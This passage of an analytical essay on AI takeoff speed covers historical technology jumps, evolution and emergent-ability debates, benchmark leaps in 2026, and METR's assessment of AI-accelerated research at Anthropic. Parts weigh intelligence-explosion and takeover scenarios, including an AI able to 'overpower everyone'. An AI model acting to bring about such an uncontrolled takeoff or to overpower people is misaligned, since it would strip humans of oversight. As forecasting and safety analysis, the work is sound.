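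If a second insight of that size came now, developers would already have the text and clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more. They also know that much more efficient learning is possible. A child of thirteen has heard perhaps a hundred million words, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Llama 3.1 was trained on, although the child has also had a body, teachers and a brain that evolution prepared. Someone who found a way for models to learn even a hundred times more from each word could apply it at full scale within months, using text from which current models have learned only a small part of what they could. This is the strongest remaining form of both Bostrom's argument and Yudkowsky's. The discoverers would probably expect the jump, because they would test the method on small models first and find a steeper scaling curve than usual, but their company could keep it secret until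 the large model was finished.

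## Evidence of jumps in past technologies, in brains and in AI test scores

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which ran from 2015 to 2020, examined how often technologies have jumped. The rarer such jumps are, the stronger the reason someone needs to predict one in AI.

### Thirty-eight trends

The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered readers a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion they looked for something measurable, such as, for the cotton gin, the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They left out many suggestions for lack of data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 fields.

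For each new record, a researcher modeled the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, measured any jump against it, and judged whether the trend was clear enough to make the record surprising. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" if the trend was clear enough.

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but only 20 were robust, and only 14 of those were worth a century or more. Ten events produced these 14 jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

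- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second working telegraph cables across the Atlantic
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, which German forces used in the First World War and which fired shells 25 miles up
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at a far higher temperature than earlier materials

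Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for about 14% of a trend's progress.

Some of these jumps followed years of progress that the record didn't include. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have beaten the trend for ships by about six years. But it couldn't fly nearly far enough, so ships kept the record while aeroplanes got faster. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown finally crossed in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record rose in one day to reflect sixteen years of improvement in aeroplanes. AI Impacts measures this as a jump of 351 years. The missile of 1957 followed the same pattern, and Grace notes that someone who watched rockets as well as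 aeroplanes could have predicted it.

Other jumps happened because someone wanted an unusual object. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for another forty years. Grace found that secondary features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. This slightly supports the gradualist view, since AI companies work hard on the main feature customers pay for.

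Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

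Neither of the study's two AI trends jumped by ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 data point four years ahead of trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. But ten years is a demanding threshold for a field that moves this fast. As of late 2026, the transformer was published less than ten years ago. A jump equal to two or three years of progress at the current pace would fall well below AI Impacts' threshold and could still matter enormously.

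### The bomb and the antibiotic

Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump in the study. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. In just over a thousand years, chemists had raised this figure from about 0.5 for gunpowder to a little under 2, or not quite two doublings. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500, another eleven doublings. At the old pace, these would have taken around 7,000 years, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, and other reasonable readings of the old trend still give more than 3,000. Progress stayed fast afterward, and the best weapons of 1960 were about five million times as potent as TNT.

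The cost of an explosion shows no such jump. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. An additional bomb of Fat Man's type cost about $335 million and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out to about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the wartime development project over the nine bombs that the United States had built by 1946 raises the figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Nuclear explosions later became very cheap, and an American plan from 2013 implies a cost of roughly $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

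AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason for the difference. When people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for improvements and find many small ones, so progress is smooth. Armies cared more about cost than about power per kilogram. This is plausible, but it is easy to find the smooth measure afterwards and decide that it was the important one. In August 1945, the ability to destroy a city with one aeroplane mattered more than the explosion's cost per ton.

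Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that when Yudkowsky compares AI with nuclear physics, he means a different event, the behaviour of a single pile of uranium. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes how Enrico Fermi's team built one in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction levels off if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. When he let k reach 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

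Adding bricks steadily therefore produced an abrupt change in behaviour. Fermi knew that the neutron count would keep rising this time because he understood k. Anyone who extrapolated from the count alone would have expected it to level off, as it had after every earlier adjustment. The nearest equivalents of k for AI are the growth exponent and the returns to research, and nobody can calculate either nearly as precisely as Fermi could calculate k.

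Penicillin produced no jump in progress against syphilis, although it usually gets the credit for the disease's collapse. Doctors first treated a patient with it in 1941, and American companies mass-produced it from 1942 to 1944. AI Impacts found that the largest departure from trend in American syphilis deaths came in about 1940 and equaled only five years of progress, and that in mid-1942 the country had made just enough penicillin to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years. The largest change in a single year equaled four years of progress, but the figures start in 1941, so there is little earlier trend to compare it with.

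Penicillin wasn't clearly better at curing syphilis than the older treatment. Arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of patients who completed the course, while an early figure for penicillin was 85%. But the older course took about a year and could poison the patient, and perhaps only a quarter of patients completed a curative dose. Penicillin took about eight days. If nearly everyone finishes the shorter course, the share of patients who start treatment and are cured rises from about 23% to 85%. That looks much more like a jump, but AI Impacts had no long record of this measure to compare it with.

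### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its 32% is at best an upper limit for technologies in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Its judgment, based on reading about each one, is that 19 made a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the technologies (24%) made a big jump.

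These are one person's quick judgements, and the author admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. The author guessed that about a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four in fifty. A comment from an AI Impacts researcher gives this guess some support, reporting that three of the eight technologies AI Impacts had also studied had made a large robust jump. Roughly one technology in ten seems a reasonable starting point. The author then raised the figure to 30% for AI, without a formal method.

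The measured size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher expects. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships were growing exponentially. But the largest warships of the Royal Navy had followed something closer to a hyperbola, which reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. (No ship of infinite size followed.)

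Heavy spending can cause a jump without any new idea, and it partly explains the jump that came with the first nuclear weapons. One commenter on the essay considers whether a government could do the same with AI through a secret trillion-dollar project. Such a project would have spent about 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. Based on how fast spending on computing was growing, the commenter calculates that it would have been slightly under four years ahead of trend. Such a surprise is harder to arrange now because the leading projects cost far more.

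Another commenter thinks the exercise is nearly useless because, with enough hindsight and enough variables, people can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter suggests asking how progress looked to the people it affected, and whether large ships improved "continuously" from the viewpoint of the Aztecs or of Tokugawa Japan. This is a fair objection to using smooth graphs to reassure people, but the graphs can still be useful, since someone in Japan who had followed European shipbuilding would have had decades of warning.

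### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky thinks evolution provides a better precedent than ships and bombs, because it concerns intelligence itself. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the argument. Yudkowsky had already cited the fourfold gap between chimpanzee and human brains against Hanson. The step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee was about as large in neurons but produced only a somewhat cleverer animal, while the step to humans led to mathematics, spaceships and nuclear bombs. AI developers might likewise scale up their models several times with ordinary results, then do it once more and get a system that can overpower everyone.

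*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also argues from the same history that improving a mind doesn't demand exponentially growing effort. If better brains had become steeply harder to evolve, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't take ten times as long. In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

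People and chimpanzees have been evolving separately for about seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's seventy-year history is about one year. Astral Codex Ten makes this comparison but calls it very forced, and it is, because nothing suggests that the two histories should run at proportional speeds.

Christiano replies that evolution never selected for technology itself. Chimpanzees that were better at science wouldn't have had more surviving offspring, so natural selection didn't improve that ability. Quite simple changes to a chimpanzee's brain might have produced a capable engineer, but evolution could have gone millions of years without making them. Once such abilities started to help our ancestors survive, selection could improve them quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares this with a company that makes excellent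 products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". AI companies, unlike evolution, select for usefulness from the start. If a simple change would make their product ten times better, they should make it as soon as they can, so simple improvements shouldn't go unmade for long. On this view, an AI about as close to human level as a chimpanzee would already be quite useful, because its developers would have built it to be useful.

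Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they lack generality. Humans weren't selected to build nuclear reactors either, but brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people happened to be general enough for nuclear physics. He accepts that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it, but not that they must therefore pass through a long stage of almost-general systems with modest effects.

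I think Christiano's reply succeeds at the narrower task of blocking the inference from evolution to AI.

AI progress could still come in jumps, because developers can only train for what they can measure, such as predicting text or reaching an answer that a computer can check. Easy improvements that neither kind of training rewards could accumulate undiscovered. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks was a mild example. It seems mostly to have made existing abilities reliable, and several companies found it within months of each other.

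Culture complicates both readings. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 and industry about 250. Most of the growth in human power therefore came long after brains reached their present size, as people added to what earlier generations had learned. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, and much better at learning from others. Two-year-olds are far less able than adults, but the result suggests a talent for learning from other people came before the rest of our advantage.

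Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities took off because culture let people pass on what they had learned in a lifetime, which genes could not do. AI training never had that bottleneck, since language models start by learning from the written record. If so, we may learn little from the human case about what a larger AI model would do.

Culture could still involve a threshold. Chimpanzees have traditions too, such as cracking nuts with stones, but these hardly build on one another. If a species loses knowledge as fast as it gains it, copying its elders slightly more faithfully could be enough for knowledge to accumulate in every generation, much as one more layer of bricks made the chain reaction in Fermi's pile self-sustaining. General reasoning also seems to have arrived at about the same time as cumulative culture, so it is hard to tell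 which mattered more. The comparable threshold for AI would be systems that quickly build on one another's discoveries. Current models pass on discoveries mainly through the training of their successors.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) claimed that AI had already shown many small jumps. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply at that size. The paper listed dozens of similar cases. These worried people who expected a jump, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

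Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Most of the tests gave no credit for nearly right answers. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability q completes the task with probability q^50.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
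| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 94% | 54% | 4.5% |
| 96% | 66% | 13% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 60.5% |

Between 90% and 99%, accuracy per step rises by a tenth, while success on the long task rises more than a hundredfold.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits a model would have to change to correct its answer, performance improved smoothly. When they used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In a large public collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right choice first. They also made image-recognition networks show "emergent" abilities by scoring them in a similarly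 strict way.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, but scoring doesn't explain every apparent jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, and then they improved. The threshold remained even with scoring that gave partial credit.

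Another sudden change that holds up is visible as a bump in the curve of prediction error itself. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports that early in training, small language models suddenly become much better at using what came earlier in a text. At the same time, they form internal circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. But this is one skill among thousands, and when many such skills arrive at different times, their combined effect on the error can look smooth.

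Some emergent abilities can also be predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller model size. They used the shift in this threshold to predict, in some cases, whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability without the extra training. This gives useful warning only to someone who already knows which ability to test for.

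### One kind of progress, several curves

Chess shows how far the shape of a curve depends on the measure. Ord points out that papers describe chess programs as improving only linearly because they use Elo ratings, which are logarithms of the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year and regularly plays a fixed opponent that starts 400 points ahead. Ignoring draws, its progress looks like this:

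| Year | Rating compared with the opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −400 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 4 | −200 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 8 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 | 91% |

For the same games, the rating follows a straight line, the odds of winning follow an exponential curve, and the share of games won follows an S-curve. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which measure is the natural one, and the same problem affects measures of AI in general.

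It also affects how AI Impacts counts jumps. Suppose a model improves at a constant rate on the 50-step task, with its error rate per step halving every year from 20% to 10% to 5%. Its success rate rises from 0.0014% to 0.5% to 7.7%. Measured against a straight line, the second gain equals about 14 years of progress in one year, a 13-year jump. Measured against an exponential, the same gain falls short of the trend, because the success rate grew about 360-fold in the first year and only 15-fold in the second.

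### The leaps of 2026

The sharpest recent jump is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.50%, according to a later revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

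In percentage points, progress sped up about threefold, from roughly 7 points a month before July to 24 a month after it. But the odds, meaning the score divided by 100 minus the score, roughly tripled every month in the first period and grew slightly more slowly in the second. With only three readings, from different companies' models, neither description is very reliable. By AI Impacts' method, the September score was about three months ahead of a straight line through the two earlier ones. This method can't measure the larger proportional gain, from March to July, because the test had no earlier trend to compare it with.

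The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. This 37-point difference is larger than the gain between July and September.

On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026, after it found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Faulty problems could have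 lowered the early scores somewhat, but they can't explain most of a rise this large.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, shows nothing like these leaps. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. A later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra amounts to about 16 points a year, which puts Astra less than two months ahead of either trend, too little to be a visible jump.

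The leaps and the steady index are compatible. Epoch AI's method assumes that each test has a difficulty and a steepness, and that each extra point of ability multiplies a model's odds of success on the test by a fixed factor. The index is therefore similar to an Elo rating, and when it rises in a straight line, the odds of success grow exponentially. Suppose that two points of ability double the odds on some test. At 15 points a year, a score of 0.5% becomes about 48% a year later, even though the pace of underlying progress has not changed.

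ARC-AGI-3 moved faster than that. Its odds doubled more than eight times in under six months, while the index would have risen by about seven points. Either the test is extraordinarily steep, or developers improved the skills it requires much faster than they improved AI in general. Test writers also choose problems that current models fail, so a new test nearly always starts at the bottom of its S-curve, where any large change in score must be a leap upward.

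The smoothness of the index also has limits as evidence. The index averages dozens of scores, so a sudden gain in one important skill, such as designing AI experiments, could barely change it. Once models solve nearly everything in the hardest tests, as they now do in FrontierMath Tier 4, those tests can't measure how much better the next model is.

Changing the scale can straighten any smooth curve, but it can't change the order in which systems appeared or fill a gap between one system and the next. The best evidence of a real jump in ability would therefore be a system that far outperformed the one before it on many unrelated tests, including tests with partial credit, without a matching increase in computing. The scores of 2026 don't show this. A leap on a single all-or-nothing test is weaker evidence about a system's ability, but it can show a good deal about its usefulness. Someone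 who needs a correct proof or a working program gets little from 49 correct steps out of 50, so a rise in the success rate from 0.5% to 60% is a real change for that person, even if a researcher tracking the accuracy of each step could have predicted it.

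## Whether AI that does AI research is causing a sudden acceleration

A sudden improvement in AI's ability to do AI research would matter more than one in any other skill, because it could speed up every later improvement. AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, and in November 2026 METR published a detailed assessment of how much faster one of these companies has become.

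### Once around the loop

Improving a language model starts with an idea, such as a change to the training method or the data, and AI systems can already find some useful ideas by themselves. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, which found changes that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of training on its own, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of METR's assessment, although researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described "signs of life".

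AI has taken over much more of the next stage, writing the code for an experiment. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this increases a researcher's whole output. Coding is only part of the job, so the increase is less than eightfold, but it was more than twofold in every model he tried. For example, if code and everything else contribute equally and multiply each other's effect, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, the figure falls to 2. He notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

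The experiment then has to run, which takes chips and time. A clever design may reduce both, but thinking faster doesn't make a given training run finish sooner. Afterwards someone has to judge the result, especially whether a gain on a small model will hold for a model thousands of times larger. In early 2025 Eth and Davidson reported that the best AI systems could beat human experts at some AI research tasks when both had two hours, but that people did better with more time. That human advantage has probably shrunk a great deal, since the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

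Finally, the company trains the successor on a large cluster. The new model can help with research as soon as its training ends, long before customers see it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Anthropic's staff could therefore be working with systems that outsiders couldn't test. The dates don't establish the generation time, because training runs can overlap and the models need not be successive generations.

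So people remain in charge and AI mostly assists them, but this is changing quickly. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research work Claude "leads" under human supervision, and the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

### What METR measured

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on work that METR's staff did at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people held around fifteen interviews and studied test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, computing used in training, headcount, and records of how much Anthropic's staff used AI. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. It did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

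METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Most of the project's staff held this view, but there was considerable disagreement.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the statistical error in one analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone are decent but not overwhelming evidence.

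Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defended the redactions by saying that an exact account of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

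This makes the result hard for outsiders to judge. The hidden evidence may be much stronger than the index, as METR's wording implies, but METR also says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a commercial reason to appear to be making rapid progress. However, METR's staff drew the conclusions themselves, and several things they were free to publish, such as their internal disagreements and doubts about bottlenecks, make the result look weaker.

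### Why the public index still looks steady

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, with no visible change around October 2025. This doesn't rule out that Anthropic doubled its pace, for three reasons.

First, public indices leave out unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure because it added data from unreleased models. If a company starts waiting three months longer to release its models, a public chart will fall three months further behind the laboratory, and a real acceleration can look like steady progress for a while.

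The second reason is that the public record follows the best model from any company. Suppose the record rises by 15 points in a year, while a company that started 10 points behind gains 25. The company has improved much faster than the record but only drawn level with it. METR's estimate of the speed-up was 1.4 times when it included all developers' models, well below the figure for Anthropic alone. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations for the gap are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that its models are less closely tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

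Third, the comparison periods differ. Epoch AI found that the speed of progress nearly doubled in about April 2024. METR's baseline begins a month earlier, so it lies almost entirely in the faster period. A public index could show one acceleration in 2024 while Anthropic went through another in 2025. But METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow for other reasons, in which case part of the doubling would be a recovery.

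### A faster rate or a single step

A year at 1.9 times the old rate of progress equals 1.9 years at the old rate, or 0.9 years more than expected, with a confidence interval of half a year to 1.8 years. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding that benchmark progress over the past year matched the progress made from October 2023 to October 2025.

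AI Impacts would count this as a discontinuity of about eleven months if nobody had measured progress in between. With monthly measurements, each would be a little under a month ahead of trend. Progress would have to run at eleven times the old rate to reach the ten-year threshold in a single year.

A surplus of 0.9 years could also come from one leap followed by a return to the old pace, which would be a jump in the strict sense, though a small one. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a single step up at Claude Mythos, a powerful model from 2026, with the same slope before and after. He argues that the unreleased models' scores rule this out because they continue upwards on the steeper line.

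The two readings imply very different futures. Suppose the old pace was 10 index points a year. A one-time step of 9 points on top of the old pace gives a gain of 19 points after one year and 39 after three. A lasting pace of 19 points a year gives the same gain after one year but 57 points after three. The faster pace is the better supported reading, though the evidence for it comes from a handful of models over a few months. On that reading, the largest measured acceleration so far is a change in slope.

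This is a large change. On a test where every two points on the Epoch index double the odds of success, a gain of 15 points a year multiplies the odds by about 180 each year, while a gain 1.9 times as large multiplies them by nearly 20,000. For anyone who needed answers to the questions on that test, one extra year of progress could turn a useless system into a reliable one.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

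An acceleration counts as feedback only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. The remaining possible causes are the use of AI and ordinary ones such as better management, new hires or a productive new line of research. METR thinks the ordinary causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

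Infobae and Bot Mutiny both report METR's guess that AI supplies about 80% of the increase in the rate of progress, which METR considered very uncertain. If Anthropic's progress runs at twice the old rate and that guess is right, the company would be moving at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI would be multiplying its pace by about 1.7.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips.

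Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's for some time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and be able to plausibly attribute this to AI doing the research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just under two, that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

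METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

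### Does research pay for the next round of research?

After doubling, the pace could level off or rise much more steeply. For a loop confined to software, which of these happens depends partly on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1.

Eth and Davidson judge that r is probably above 1. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. For language models, they start from Ho and colleagues' estimate that the computing needed for training halves every 8 months (range 5 to 14). A rougher estimate is that the cost of running a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months. The first estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training, and the second includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson choose a value between the two, six months, for both training and running models.

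We can calculate r by dividing the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of efficiency. If the number of researchers doubles every year and efficiency doubles every six months, r is 2. If efficiency doubles every 14 months, at the slow end of the published range, r is 0.86. Uncertainty about efficiency alone is therefore enough to change the answer from an explosion to a slowdown.

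Their estimate could be too low, because it counts only efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that new abilities, such as following instructions or reasoning step by step, may have contributed more to AI software than doing old tasks more efficiently. They also found similar or faster progress in translation and some games. Image recognition improved more slowly, with efficiency doubling around every 15 months. Close to half of all classes of algorithm in computer science had hardly improved in decades, so research does not guarantee a steady supply of better methods.

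A more serious problem is that computing grew alongside the number of researchers. If larger clusters produced part of the gains, a formula that credits all the gains to people will overstate what additional AI researchers could do with the same clusters. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make this problem worse. They found that the transformer's advantage over earlier designs grew with scale, so some of the apparent gains from better software depend on bigger machines.

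Eth and Davidson argue that ordinary software improvements that feed back into research could produce dramatically better systems within months of full automation, without a discontinuous jump in ability.

### Whether chips hold the researchers back

If a company suddenly had ten times as many excellent researchers but no more chips, the effect on progress would depend on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

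The table shows how much total research effort rises when computing stays fixed and labour grows, if the two start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they measured how far the companies shifted from people to chips. In their first specification, research computing per employee rose 2.58% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing. This gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that a limited supply of chips would not stop an explosion.

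Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw computing. If researchers can learn only from models close to the size of the best ones, a company's supply of experiments is its research computing divided by the computing in its largest training runs. The computing used in those runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. If computing costs a tenth as much but the largest model uses a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments as they became more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10, a negative value that is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

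The same data thus support both the top row of the table and the second row from the bottom, or worse. The data are also poor. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because their only report of that ratio was for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second specification, where it amounts to assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed.

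In the worked example with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, software alone had a growth exponent of 1.3, which is above the threshold. That result holds if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and computing has half the weight, the exponent drops to 0.9 and growth is slower than exponential. If σ is below 1, unlimited AI labour eventually adds nothing, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

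Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to ease the shortage by making each experiment cheaper. This doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second specification. An algorithm that halves the cost of training lets a company repeat last year's experiments at half price, but the company also uses it to make its best model more powerful, and an experiment at that new level costs as much as before. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments remain informative as the best models improve. AI could help by becoming better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't account for this possibility.

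### What a doubled pace implies about the bottleneck

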